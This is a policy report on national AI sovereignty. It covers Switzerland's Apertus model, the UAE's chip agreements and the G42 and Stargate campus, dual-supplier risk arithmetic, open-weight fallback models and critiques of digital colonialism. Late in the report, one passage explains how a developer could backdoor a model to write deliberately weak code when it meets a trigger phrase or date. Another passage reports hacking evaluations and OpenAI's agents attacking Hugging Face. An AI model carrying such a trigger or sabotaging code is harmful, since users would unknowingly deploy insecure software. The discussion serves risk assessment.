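Switzerland spent the least and did not try to build a leading model. Its two federal technical universities, in Zurich and Lausanne, and its national supercomputing centre released the language model Apertus in September 2025. The universities' governing board had set aside about 20 million francs over four years for their wider AI initiative. The researchers already had access to Alps, a public supercomputer with more than 10,000 Nvidia processors. They used up to 4,096 of these to train the larger, 70-billion-parameter version of Apertus.

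The makers of Apertus disclosed more about their model than Mistral and the Korean teams did about theirs. Along with the weights, they published the training code, the method for assembling the data, and copies of the model saved during training. Another team with enough chips could therefore study or repeat each step, which addresses the complaint about learning better than any other programme here does. The training data covered more than 1,000 languages, and about 40 per cent of it was not in English.

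Apertus is well behind the leading models in general ability, and at 70 billion parameters it is one-fortieth the size of Kimi K3. But CNAS reports that the Canton of Ticino trained it further to translate confidential documents, and that the resulting model did this better than Meta's Llama Scout. A government office that cannot send its papers to a foreign server may prefer such a model to a more capable one it can reach only over the internet.

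The chips are the main foreign part, but Apertus needs so few that it would easily survive an American withdrawal. Its 70 billion weights take about 140 gigabytes of memory at the usual precision, which a handful of chips can hold. K-EXAONE 2.0 has 750 billion, and LG opened a free online service for its successor because users had complained that they lacked the equipment to run models of that size. A canton could keep Apertus running for many years with a few spare machines. The model would become outdated before the hardware failed, and Alps could train a replacement only while its own chips lasted.

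### American products sold as sovereignty

Stanford HAI concluded from companies' mid-2026 offerings that commercial "sovereign" products often replace one form of dependence with another. Nvidia, for example, sells complete computing sites that it calls AI factories, and Stanford HAI found them in 25 countries. The buyer owns the machines and can keep sensitive data at home, but would have to rewrite much of its software to switch to a rival's chips. CNAS makes the same point about governments that build data centres to avoid relying on American cloud providers but then fill them with American chips.

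OpenAI's offer gives the buyer less control. Under its OpenAI for Countries initiative, which had 18 partnerships by June 2026, it adapts its models to local languages and may help finance a domestic data centre to run them. Even if the models run domestically, the partner only gets access to them. It cannot inspect the underlying models or retrain them independently. OpenAI can also change its plans unilaterally, as it did when it shelved its British data centre project.

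Stanford HAI has taken money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and one of the study's authors consults for Google. The funding is little reason to doubt the conclusion, since it is unwelcome to these companies. A more serious limitation is that the researchers relied on public announcements, which show what the companies promised but not how much control a ministry has once the system is running.

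The American government argues that buying American technology is compatible with sovereignty. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, said at the AI summit in Delhi in February 2026 that no country could realistically make every part of an AI system. He said sovereignty meant a country owning and using the best technology for its own people, instead of waiting while it tried to become self-sufficient. The four programmes partly support his argument, since all of them rely on American chips and would be worse off without them. But "owning" fits a purchased chip much better than a model that stays on its developer's servers.

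The administration promotes this idea through an export programme that Trump ordered in July 2025, now called the American SI Exports Program, for "Super Intelligence". The Commerce Department received 78 applications and named 33 groups of companies on 16 November 2026, with Microsoft and IBM among the leaders, as Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs* reported. Each group offers a complete package of hardware, data tools, models, security and applications. American officials will promote the packages to foreign governments, and the groups get priority for export licences and federal financing, according to IT之家's *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海*. Another aim is to keep customers from turning to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei, as Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft among over two dozen* explains.

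Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warned in June, in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, that the administration risked approving deals the industry would pursue anyway. Complete packages also suit a country with no AI industry better than they suit India or South Korea, which want American chips for their own models. A second route, opened on 30 November, suits India and South Korea better because companies can bid for a single foreign deal and supply only the layers the customer wants.

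Neither route removes the power that Lutnick used in June. Priority treatment helps a buyer get its chips sooner, but the sale may still need an American licence. Around the time it named the 33 groups, the Commerce Department extended its licence requirement for advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. CNAS advised Washington to stop hoping that other countries would adopt the whole American system and to make access more predictable and reliable. The announced benefits go mostly to the sellers, and none is a promise to the buyer that supply will continue.

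## American conditions on AI in the United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates gets American AI chips on easier terms than any of its neighbours, and it has accepted unusual conditions in return. Its leading AI company broke with Chinese suppliers, American companies are to run most of the computing in its largest data centres, and its government promised to invest heavily in the United States. The chips will be located in the UAE, but the US Commerce Department decides which organisations there may receive them.

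### Microsoft's stake in G42

Most of these arrangements run through G42, an Abu Dhabi AI group controlled by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the country's national security adviser and the president's brother. American officials worried that China could get advanced American technology through the company. In late 2023 G42 said it would cut its ties with Chinese technology firms, sell its investments in China and stop building on Chinese technology, according to Middle East AI News' *Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment a pivotal moment for G42*.

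In April 2024 Microsoft (2024) announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake and that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, would join G42's board. The two companies also signed a binding "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement", to which neither the American nor the Emirati government is a party. The companies drew it up in consultation with both governments and promised to follow American and international rules on trade, security and responsible AI, as Gulf News reported. Microsoft said that the agreement would require checks on who used its technology and bar Chinese firms from training models with it. Microsoft could claim financial penalties from G42 through arbitration in London.

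In December 2024, the Commerce Department added its own limits when it licensed Microsoft to ship advanced chips to an Emirati data centre. According to press reports, Microsoft had to deny data centre access to anyone who was in China or who worked for the Chinese government or a China-based company.

Fuel buyers under the NPT answer to inspectors from an international agency, whereas G42 answered first to Microsoft, which owned part of it and profited from its growth. Microsoft had good reason to make sure G42 kept Washington's trust, but also a commercial reason to overlook small breaches.

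### The campus in Abu Dhabi

In May 2025 President Trump and the Emirati president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, unveiled plans for a 26-square-kilometre AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a capacity of 5 gigawatts, almost the full output of the country's four nuclear reactors. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the Rand Corporation, calculated in The National (2025) that it could support up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips.

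G42 is to build the campus and American companies are to operate it. According to the US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the computing power is reserved for the largest American cloud companies and other approved providers, who would serve customers up to 3,200 kilometres away, an area with nearly half the world's population. Most Emirati users would therefore be customers of American companies inside their own country.

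G42 also gets chips for itself. The agreement reportedly lets the Emirates import 500,000 advanced chips a year, with 20 per cent going to G42, according to Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*. That would be 100,000 chips a year, more than twice the number India's AI Mission offers in total.

The first phase is a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, which G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank. In January 2026 the Emirati AI minister, Omar Al Olama, put the cost at more than $30 billion, 50% more than the first forecast. *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says* (Cabral, 2026) applied that figure to all 5 gigawatts, but Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* applied it to the first gigawatt only. Reuters' version is more plausible, because $30 billion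 spread over 2.5 million chips would be $12,000 per chip, including buildings, and a B200 chip alone costs more than that.

Progress on the Stargate campus is hard to confirm. The contractor had put up the buildings for the first 200 megawatts by February 2026, according to Zawya's *ALEC says work is progressing on the first 200MW of Stargate*, and the first chips under the 2025 agreement arrived by May. Zawya's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reported that officials promised in June to have 500 megawatts by the end of the year, though most other accounts give 200. At the end of October, The National still expected the 200 megawatts that year but could not tell how far the work had got (*UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, 2026). Everything after the first gigawatt was still only planned.

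### Chip licences and their conditions

In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. According to AI Spectrum India, G42 said it would run them under its own compliance system, which the department had approved.

On 10 July 2026 the department made a much broader change, moving the Emirates out of a group of countries that included China and Yemen and into one with South Korea, India and much of Europe. Emirati forces had carried out dozens of air strikes on Iran during that year's war, and Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran* described the change as a reward for that help. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) also cited Emirati support in the war, and said the Emirates had reaffirmed a promise to match their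 AI investments at home with investments in American data centres.

The 2026 rule *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, published in the Federal Register, lets Emirati government agencies receive advanced chips without a licence. It does the same for the American companies it lists, such as Amazon, Apple and xAI, and for two Emirati companies, G42 and its subsidiary Core42. Every other buyer in the Emirates, including government-owned companies, still needs a licence.

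G42 and Core42 will lose their exemption after 6 April 2027 unless they become American companies or the department approves them again. Emirati officials have indicated that G42 plans to become an American company by selling a majority stake to American investors. This would keep the Emirates' leading AI company supplied, but the Emirates would give up ownership of most of it.

The exemption offers less security than a long-term contract. The department issued the rule without asking for public comment and could presumably withdraw it the same way. It also kept its controls on particular end uses and users, including the military-intelligence regulation that Lutnick cited against Anthropic in June.

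Emirati access to chips also depends on American politics. Four days before Trump's second inauguration, Tahnoon and other investors agreed to pay $500 million for 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm, later used that company's digital currency to buy a $2 billion stake in the crypto exchange Binance. The July rule promises MGX's chip applications a favourable review, and Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded that Lutnick testify, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). The White House denies any conflict of interest, and the war is enough to explain the rule's timing. But Democrats, who won both houses of Congress in November, have called the investment a conflict of interest.

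### The American worry about China

Earlier administrations refused these terms because they feared that the technology would leak to China, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology*. A Chinese company could more easily train a model by renting computing time through an intermediary than by stealing thousands of server racks from a guarded campus. The 2025 agreement therefore requires providers to check their customers' identities. Tseng (2026) reported in *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* that the Commerce Department issued a further rule on 15 November 2026 to stop companies based in China from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres.

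Theft by hackers or insiders is a separate danger. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, granted that the Emirates had been a great partner against Iran, but said this did not show that they could keep a data centre secure. His doubt matters more as American developers start to run their best models there, because a spy could steal a model by copying its weights from one server, without taking any chips. The Emirates have proposed a platform that would let partners verify where American chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement*.

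The administration argues that selling the chips ties the region to American suppliers. In The National's *Trump AI diplomacy* (2025), Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, said that the deals would "help lock in the American tech stack". That might reassure American critics, but it also implies that the buyer will find it hard to switch to other suppliers.

### Iranian strikes on data centres

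In March 2026 Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April Iran's armed forces published a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed its location, which had not been publicly known. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, where American troops are stationed.

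Six people told Reuters that the Emirati authorities have since been revising the plan. Four of them said the single campus would probably become a network of smaller sites across the country. Some also described plans for air defences, blast-resistant concrete and underground halls. Two said officials were considering putting military data inside mountains. The same two expected the first phase to go ahead with added protection. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

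Dispersal makes the project more expensive and may make it less useful. Each site needs its own grid connection, backup generators and cooling, and large training runs work best when the chips are close together. Iran renewed the threat in October, when Mohsen Rezaei, a former commander of its Revolutionary Guard, warned that data centres across the region could become targets if the fighting resumed. A hostile neighbour may be able to destroy a domestic data centre even if no outside supplier can switch off its power. Iran's own enrichment plants had proved just as vulnerable to American and Israeli bombs.

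### Emirati models

The Emirates host other countries' models and also develop their own. The Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre in Abu Dhabi, published the weights of Falcon 180B in 2023. It was one of the largest open-weight models of its time, and the institute trained it on up to 4,096 Nvidia chips rented through Amazon's cloud. The same year, G42 and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence released Jais, a model for Arabic and English, which they trained on a supercomputer in California built by the American company Cerebras.

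In 2025 the university and G42 released K2 Think, a 32-billion-parameter model designed to reason through problems in steps. They built it from weights published by the Chinese company Alibaba. G42 had given up Chinese suppliers two years earlier, but anyone can download a published model without a supplier's help. The university has since built a new version on its own 70-billion-parameter model.

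Through these projects, Emirati institutions have learned to train models about the size of Switzerland's Apertus, and one considerably larger. But the makers of Falcon 180B and Jais rented American machines, so they didn't need a data centre in the Emirates. The campus will give such teams more computing power nearby if G42 reserves part of its share for them.

The government itself has turned to OpenAI for its most ambitious plans. On 2 November 2026 Abu Dhabi announced that OpenAI's models would help officials check permit applications against the rules, starting with food imports. The state oil company, ADNOC, will use them across its operations, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi Crown Prince meets OpenAI's Sam Altman* (2026). In both cases the models run on chips inside the Emirates.

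### Capability or relocated dependence

Supporters of the bargain can point out that the country already controls money, land and cheap energy, and that state-backed bodies plan power stations, transmission lines and much of the demand together. One $6.1 billion project, due in 2027, will combine 5.2 gigawatts of solar panels with batteries to supply 1 gigawatt day and night. The state can also train its own staff and models, and the chips that G42 receives would keep working for years if supplies stopped. American companies with billions of dollars of equipment in Abu Dhabi would lose heavily in any dispute, so the Emirates have more influence over them than an ordinary customer would.

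The campus needs all the power the state can add. According to The National's figures, the first gigawatt at full load would use almost three times as much electricity as all the country's data centres did in 2025, and the whole campus would use the equivalent of about a quarter of current national consumption. The state's ability to supply power is a strength, but power is among the layers of AI infrastructure that a supplier state can most easily find elsewhere.

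The other view is that the Emirates have moved their dependence onto their own territory. The harshest version came from Iranian state-aligned media, where Tehran Times' *Iranian strikes force UAE to dismantle plans for its AI mega-campus* claimed that Abu Dhabi "traded its national sovereignty for American hardware". The newspaper was justifying attacks on the country it criticised, and it ignored that the first phase was still going ahead. A more sober version rests on the terms of the deal, under which American companies run most of the machines and the Commerce Department decides who gets new ones.

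If Washington issued an order like the one of June 2026 and required a licence for foreigners to use OpenAI's models, OpenAI would have to cut off ADNOC and the permit office, even though their answers come from chips in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati government could still run Falcon or K2 on G42's chips, an option most Fable 5 customers lacked, but those models are weaker. It could in theory also seize the American companies' servers, but that would end the supply of new chips, and it might not get working models without the developers' co-operation.

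The dependence argument therefore holds for the best models and new chips, while the capability argument holds for everything the Emirates could keep running afterwards. Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, the government's head of cyber security, has addressed the first problem. He said in Khaleej Times' *UAE's AI build-out depends on a united approach* (2026) that operators must secure data centres as "sovereign assets", including against every vendor with remote access. But data centres operated by American companies need such access.

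### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

The Emirates have also sought a place among the states that write the rules. On 14 January 2026 they signed the founding declaration of Pax Silica, the American-led alliance that India also joined, a month after the State Department launched it. The alliance had 35 members by its second summit in June.

On 15 November the Emirates signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity with nine other members: the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore and South Korea. According to Anews, an American official expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the following week. The signatories agreed to protect both "sensitive technologies", whose theft or transfer to hostile actors would bring a military or economic advantage, and the "critical infrastructure"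 on which AI supply depends, such as ports, power and communications. They also planned five working groups. China's foreign ministry objected to "exclusive groupings".

The declaration, reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), commits its signatories to guarding technology and contains much less about sharing it. They recognise the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies" and of reducing excessive dependence, but none of them commits to supplying anything. Even Article IV of the NPT, which promises to "facilitate" exchange, requires more of suppliers. In Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies*, Erez Askal, head of Israel's national AI directorate, welcomed the declaration as "Collaborative Sovereignty", built through alliances and not in isolation. By Pettit's standard, such rules protect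 a dependent state only if they bind its supplier, and these do not require the United States to keep selling chips.

### The enrichment bargain and the AI bargain

The Emirates had made a similar choice in 2009, when they renounced enrichment in return for nuclear co-operation with the United States. Both times they accepted conditions that other states resisted, though they had to lobby for years to get the chips on easy terms. They had nothing to dismantle in 2009, whereas G42 had Chinese suppliers and investments to give up. But nobody has asked the Emirates to stop training models, so the AI bargain, unlike the nuclear one, leaves them free to learn the technology.

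The Emiratis were also much more careful about suppliers when they bought nuclear fuel. They spread their contracts over companies from several countries, so no single government could easily have stopped their reactors. In AI they have deliberately done the opposite. "We are not hedging. We are not diversifying away," the ambassador to Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, said in Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026). Diversifying was also harder in AI, since the United States sold them the chips they wanted on condition that they gave up Chinese ones.

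The Emirates' position relative to their neighbours also differs between the two bargains. The Emirates promised never to enrich uranium on their territory, while Saudi Arabia obtained an agreement in 2026 that leaves open whether it may enrich. With chips, the Emirates have the better terms. When the July rule came out, neither Saudi Arabia nor Israel had the same status, so the Saudi government now has the grievance about equal treatment that the Emirates had over enrichment.

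## Several AI suppliers and open-weight models in place of a national one

The Emirates chose to rely on one country's AI suppliers. A dependent state could instead spread its risk, as Carney suggested after the June order, by buying from several suppliers and keeping a copy of an open-weight model in reserve. If that worked well enough, the state would not need to train its own model. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend at least two independent suppliers, preferably in different producer states, plus an open-weight model run in domestic data centres. In June 2026 the US government similarly told its own national-security agencies to use models from diverse suppliers and to keep control of their systems.

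### Switching from one model to another

To switch models quickly, an organisation can put a program called a router between its software and the models. The router sends each request to the preferred model and, if no answer arrives, to the next one on a list. Most language models take text and return text, so redirecting a request can take only seconds.

Getting equally good work from the second model takes longer. Staff have usually adjusted their instructions to one model and must retest them on another. If the organisation customised a model by further training, that version usually stays on the supplier's servers. Software that carries out long tasks by itself is harder to move than a translation tool, because a small difference at one step can spoil the later ones. When Anthropic switched off its models in June, some businesses that had built them into their daily operations had to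 stop mid-task. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise organisations to rehearse the changeover regularly.

A buyer who gets the same model through two cloud companies still has only one supplier. In June, customers who used Anthropic's models through the big cloud platforms lost access at the same time as its direct customers, because the legal duty fell on the developer.

The damage also depends on how much worse the next-best model is. In programming the difference may be slight. When Qwen4-Max launched in November 2026, Alibaba's own coding tests scored it at 75.7, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol at 75.2 and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 at 74.2, according to Mint's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max AI model*. Nobody had independently verified these scores, and companies tend to publish the tests they win. If the scores are roughly right, a programmer could lose access to any one of the three models and keep working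 with another.

### Two suppliers under one government

Two suppliers protect a country only if they are unlikely to fail together. Suppose each has a 5 per cent chance, an invented figure, of cutting the country off in any given year. If the causes are unrelated, the chance that both would cut the country off in the same year is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 per cent. Even then, if each cut-off lasted 18 days, as Fable 5's did, the two would overlap only about one time in ten.

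Suppose one government controls both suppliers. Let g be the yearly chance of an order that stops both, and c the yearly chance that each supplier fails independently. If each supplier's total risk stays at 5 per cent, then c = (0.05 − g) / (1 − g), and the chance of losing both is g + (1 − g)c².

| Share of each supplier's risk due to a common order | Chance of losing both in a year | About once in |
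|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25% | 400 years |
| One fifth | 1.2% | 86 years |
| Four fifths | 4.0% | 25 years |
| All | 5.0% | 20 years |

Even if two suppliers share only a fifth of their risk, they are more than four times as likely to fail together as unrelated suppliers. The June order applied to only one company, so a customer with a second American supplier could have switched. But the shared risk has probably grown. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that other leading American developers have accepted government approval over who may use their most advanced systems.

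A Chinese supplier would protect a country against an American cut-off. If the two American suppliers always failed together and the Chinese one failed independently, the chance of losing all three would be 0.25 per cent again. But Washington and Beijing may react to the same events. American officials justified the June order by citing the danger of cyberattacks, and the Chinese commerce ministry gave the same reason for the export controls it proposed in October. If an American cut-off raised the chance of a Chinese one in the same year from 5 to 20 per cent, the chance of losing all three would be 1 per cent.

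Some suppliers are based outside the United States and China. Nolan (2026), in *Renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk*, describes how the Canadian company Cohere delivers models that customers run in their own data centres, where Cohere has no remote access and cannot end the service. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, has an obvious interest in selling this arrangement, but it does stop the supplier from switching off a model it has already delivered. The customer gives up some quality, since the fifty highest-ranked models all came from those two countries in the count that Woodward and Rogoyski use.

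### How far open-weight models lag

No government can withdraw an open-weight model from someone who has already copied it. Chinese laboratories provide nearly all the current ones, according to Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*, though Mistral and the South Korean teams also publish theirs. Cheung and Wang's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American ones in 2025, and that developers have made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen.

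Governments also build on Chinese open-weight models. Singapore's national AI programme based a recent model on Qwen, and the makers of the Emirati K2 Think also used Qwen. Malaysia chose a Chinese model for a sovereign AI project, according to Up to Speed's *China's open-source bet*, which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. Meta's Llama is still the most common base in the CNAS index, probably because many governments chose a base model when the leading open models were American.

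Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones depend on what people measure. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on short hacking exercises and on longer attacks through simulated networks, and found that the gap had narrowed during 2026 (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*). Chinese developers have been more pessimistic. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had 5 per cent as much computing power as the United States and was therefore two years behind. A co-founder of Z.ai, which makes GLM, doubted that the gap had narrowed at all.

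Kimi K3 is the best-documented test of the fallback. Moonshot launched it on 16 July and published the weights on 27 July. It ranked first on a web-design leaderboard where developers compared answers without knowing which model wrote them. The British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then measured the model's hacking ability. CAISI (2026) reports two main tests.

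In the first, the evaluators gave each model 41 recent flaws in the engine that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser and asked it to turn them into working attacks. Models earned credit for each stage they completed. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2, the best open model in June, scored 24 per cent. Kimi K3 never reached the last stage, at which the attacker can run any program on the victim's machine. The strongest closed models reached it on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

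The second test used a simulated company network with about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole path once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so six and seven times.

The network had no active defenders, and Kimi K3's overall rating rests on a single benchmark. The evaluators had also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities. Customers using the public versions would get refusals, which can hinder defenders as well as attackers. Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, used open-weight models to defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

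A ministry that fell back on Kimi K3 would therefore lose little in ordinary office work and programming, but it would be considerably worse at finding security flaws before an attacker did. It would still probably have a better model than one it had trained itself, since even LG's newest model mostly trailed GLM-5.3 in LG's own tests.

### What a downloaded copy lacks

A downloaded model does not improve on its own. Its knowledge ends with its training data, and its user gets later versions only if the developer publishes them. A state can train its copy further on new material, which Woodward and Rogoyski estimate would cost single-digit millions of dollars for a national version, but this does not make an old model equivalent to a new one.

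Running the copy also takes chips. Kimi K3 is so large that Moonshot recommends running it on 64 or more linked accelerators, the specialised chips used for AI. At the price per chip that France paid for its small AI computer, 64 would cost about €14 million. Most governments could afford that, but it would buy only one installation, which could serve a limited number of users at once. IAPP's *A view from DC* points out that publishing weights suits Beijing partly because the countries that use the models pay for the computing.

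Those chips are mostly American. The November extension of American chip licensing covers both Singapore and Malaysia, the two governments that had turned to Chinese models. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports an exception for companies headquartered in the United States that meet reporting requirements. So the easiest way for Singapore to get more chips may be through an American company's data centre, which would bring back some of the dependence that downloading a model was meant to avoid.

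Assurance about how the model will behave is the hardest thing to obtain. Nobody can read the trillions of numbers that make up a model and work out what it will do in every situation. A developer could train one to work normally until it met a particular phrase or date, and then to write software with a deliberate weakness. Testers who don't know the trigger might never find it. Running the model on an isolated machine would stop it from sending data out but would not make the code it writes secure. None of the evidence here shows that a Chinese developer has done this.

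Bias is easier to detect. Chinese companies work under strict content controls, so their models are likely to reflect official positions on some political subjects. Further training can change many of those answers if the people doing it know what to look for. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor quoted by Cheung and Wang, hopes for a subtler influence, in which countries that adopt the models will "naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms" that come with them.

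Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that independent testing, including staff, costs tens of millions of dollars a year. A state can hardly avoid this spending, because it cannot choose a good substitute for a foreign model without being able to judge the models. With a national model, the state would know who trained it and on what, and would have a team able to train the next one. These advantages shrink if the national model starts from foreign weights, as most do.

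### Restrictions in Beijing and Washington

China could also stop publishing its best models. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries proposed requiring a licence to export the core technology of large models, including their weights. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) lists three thresholds, any one of which would be enough:

- The developer used at least 10^26 calculations to train the model. No released Chinese model had reached this level, and the largest had used about a fifth of it.
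- The model has at least 2 trillion parameters. Four recent Chinese models did, including Kimi K3.
- The model ranks among the world's top ten on some measure, which could be its general ability, its safety or how often people use it.

The proposal does not cover weights that are already public or foreigners who use Chinese models through a website or app. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) adds that running a covered model on servers abroad would count as an export. The June order in the United States cut off people who were using a model online, whereas China's draft would restrict possession, which is what makes an open-weight model useful as a fallback.

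The effect could still be mild. The ministry has promised easier procedures for open-source AI, such as automatic licences, and the draft could change after the consultation that ended on 15 November. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) described the draft's scope as unsettled on 20 November, although companies already had to register exports of the listed technologies.

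Developers have since become more cautious. Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, and in December published a version with 35 billion, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026). Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, report that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of their latest models. Both kinds of model are safer to publish, but they are poorer substitutes for an American model that a government wants for cyber defence.

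Commercial motives may explain some of this. Alibaba had kept an earlier flagship closed before the ministry proposed any controls, and its managers wanted the revenue from selling access. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* that observers had predicted a crackdown since January 2025 while open releases continued, and that Xi Jinping endorsed openness in July. But a state that relies on those releases is affected in the same way whether a company or a ministry decides to stop them.

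Washington could also restrict this fallback. In July American officials were reportedly considering limits on Chinese open-weight models, and Microsoft, Nvidia, Mistral and others publicly defended open models. According to one person quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), restrictions on the use of Chinese models were still under negotiation in August. If the United States extended such limits to its allies, one government would again have power over both their main supplier and their reserve. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise states to store the weights themselves and have enough chips to run them, rather than rely on a download site or a hosted service.

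### Storing uranium and storing a model

Reactor fuel is easier to diversify because a kilogram of uranium enriched to 5 per cent is the same product whoever enriched it, and enrichers operate under several governments. A utility's reserve also keeps its value, since uranium stored for five years produces as much electricity as new uranium. Approving another maker's fuel assemblies is slow, and took Ukraine many years. Switching AI models is much faster.

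But stored weights lose value even though they never change. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability halves about every eight months. At that rate, a rival could match a two-year-old model with an eighth of the computing used to train it. Moonshot replaced Kimi K3 with K3.1 Pro within four months.

How much a state loses when it is cut off from new models depends on what it uses them for. A stored copy that translates tax forms well today will translate them just as well in 2030, if the chips last. But a model used to defend a power grid has to keep up with the attackers' models, so a state that has only a stored copy falls further behind each month the cut-off lasts.

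## Dependence described as colonialism

A stored copy of a foreign model protects a state against being cut off, but the state still relies on foreign technology. Some critics consider that reliance itself harmful and call it colonialism. Since about 2019, scholars have developed this criticism under names such as digital colonialism and data colonialism. The two best-known versions disagree about what the foreign companies control and whom they harm.

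### Infrastructure, data and labour

The sociologist Michael Kwet defines digital colonialism as the use of digital technology for the political, economic and social domination of another nation or territory. *Digital colonialism* (Kwet, 2019), a case study of South Africa, attributes this domination to American companies' control of software, hardware and network connections. A later essay by Kwet, also called *Digital colonialism*, compares this control with European rule. Colonisers used heavy machinery and cheap labour to extract raw materials, shipped them home and sold manufactured goods back. In his comparison, cloud data centres are the heavy machinery, data is the raw material and AI services are the manufactured goods. The companies with the most data make the best services, which bring them more users and more data.

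Kwet emphasizes where software runs. Free software licences let anyone study and change a program, and some governments in Latin America and Africa tried to adopt such programs in place of Microsoft's. Cloud computing removed that freedom, because users cannot change a program that runs on a company's servers. Schools are his main example. Microsoft had contracts with at least five of South Africa's nine provincial education departments and trained teachers to use its products. Pupils who grow up with one company's software tend to keep using it, and those who become programmers may prefer to write for it.

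The media scholars Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias start from data instead. In *Data colonialism* (2018), they reject the saying that data is the new oil. Oil exists in nature, whereas data exists only because someone records what people do and treats the record as free for the taking, as colonisers treated land. They call the result "an emerging social order, specifically for the appropriation of human life" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2024).

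Couldry and Mejias compare data collection with the economic function of colonialism, which made dispossession seem natural. They answer the objection that tracking a website's visitors involves no conquest or forced labour by saying that they are not comparing it with colonial violence. Because the comparison is economic, their theory covers a shopper in London as well as one in Lagos, while Kwet writes about American power over poorer countries.

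Later critics of AI have added complaints about labour, language and values. Kwet had already mentioned the workers in Africa and China who label training data, and the content moderators in India who could earn as little as $3,500 a year. In January 2023 Time magazine reported that workers in Kenya took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour for labelling violent and abusive text so that OpenAI could train a safety filter. Critics also argue that a model trained mostly on text from rich countries carries those countries' assumptions. The Chinese law professor who hoped that users of Chinese models would naturally accept China's norms was describing the same effect as a benefit to the supplier.

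### The charge in politics

India had a dispute of this kind before the academic terms were common. Facebook's Free Basics service gave phone users free access to a small set of websites, including Facebook. In February 2016 India's telecoms regulator banned operators from charging different prices for different sites. Marc Andreessen, a Facebook board member, responded on Twitter that anti-colonialism had been economically catastrophic for Indians, then deleted the message and apologised. *Digital colonialism is threatening the Global South* (Kwet, 2019) counts the cancellation of Free Basics in India as a defeat for Facebook.

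Indian business leaders also make this charge. In January 2019 Mukesh Ambani, the country's richest man and the owner of the mobile network Jio, recalled Gandhi's struggle against political colonisation and called for a new movement against "data colonisation". He wanted Indians, not global corporations, to own Indian data.

African critics have worried more about imported technology. Abeba Birhane, an Ethiopian-born cognitive scientist, argued in 2020 that Western AI is poorly suited to African problems, crowds out local products and leaves the continent dependent on foreign software. Trade negotiators face a similar argument. Goel (2021), in *The global digital divide is reminiscent of colonialism*, writes that digital colonialism can work without an army and needs only a dominant technology company, a government that promotes free digital trade and an international organisation that puts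 corporate interests first. India and South Africa stayed out of the e-commerce negotiations that other World Trade Organization members began in 2019.

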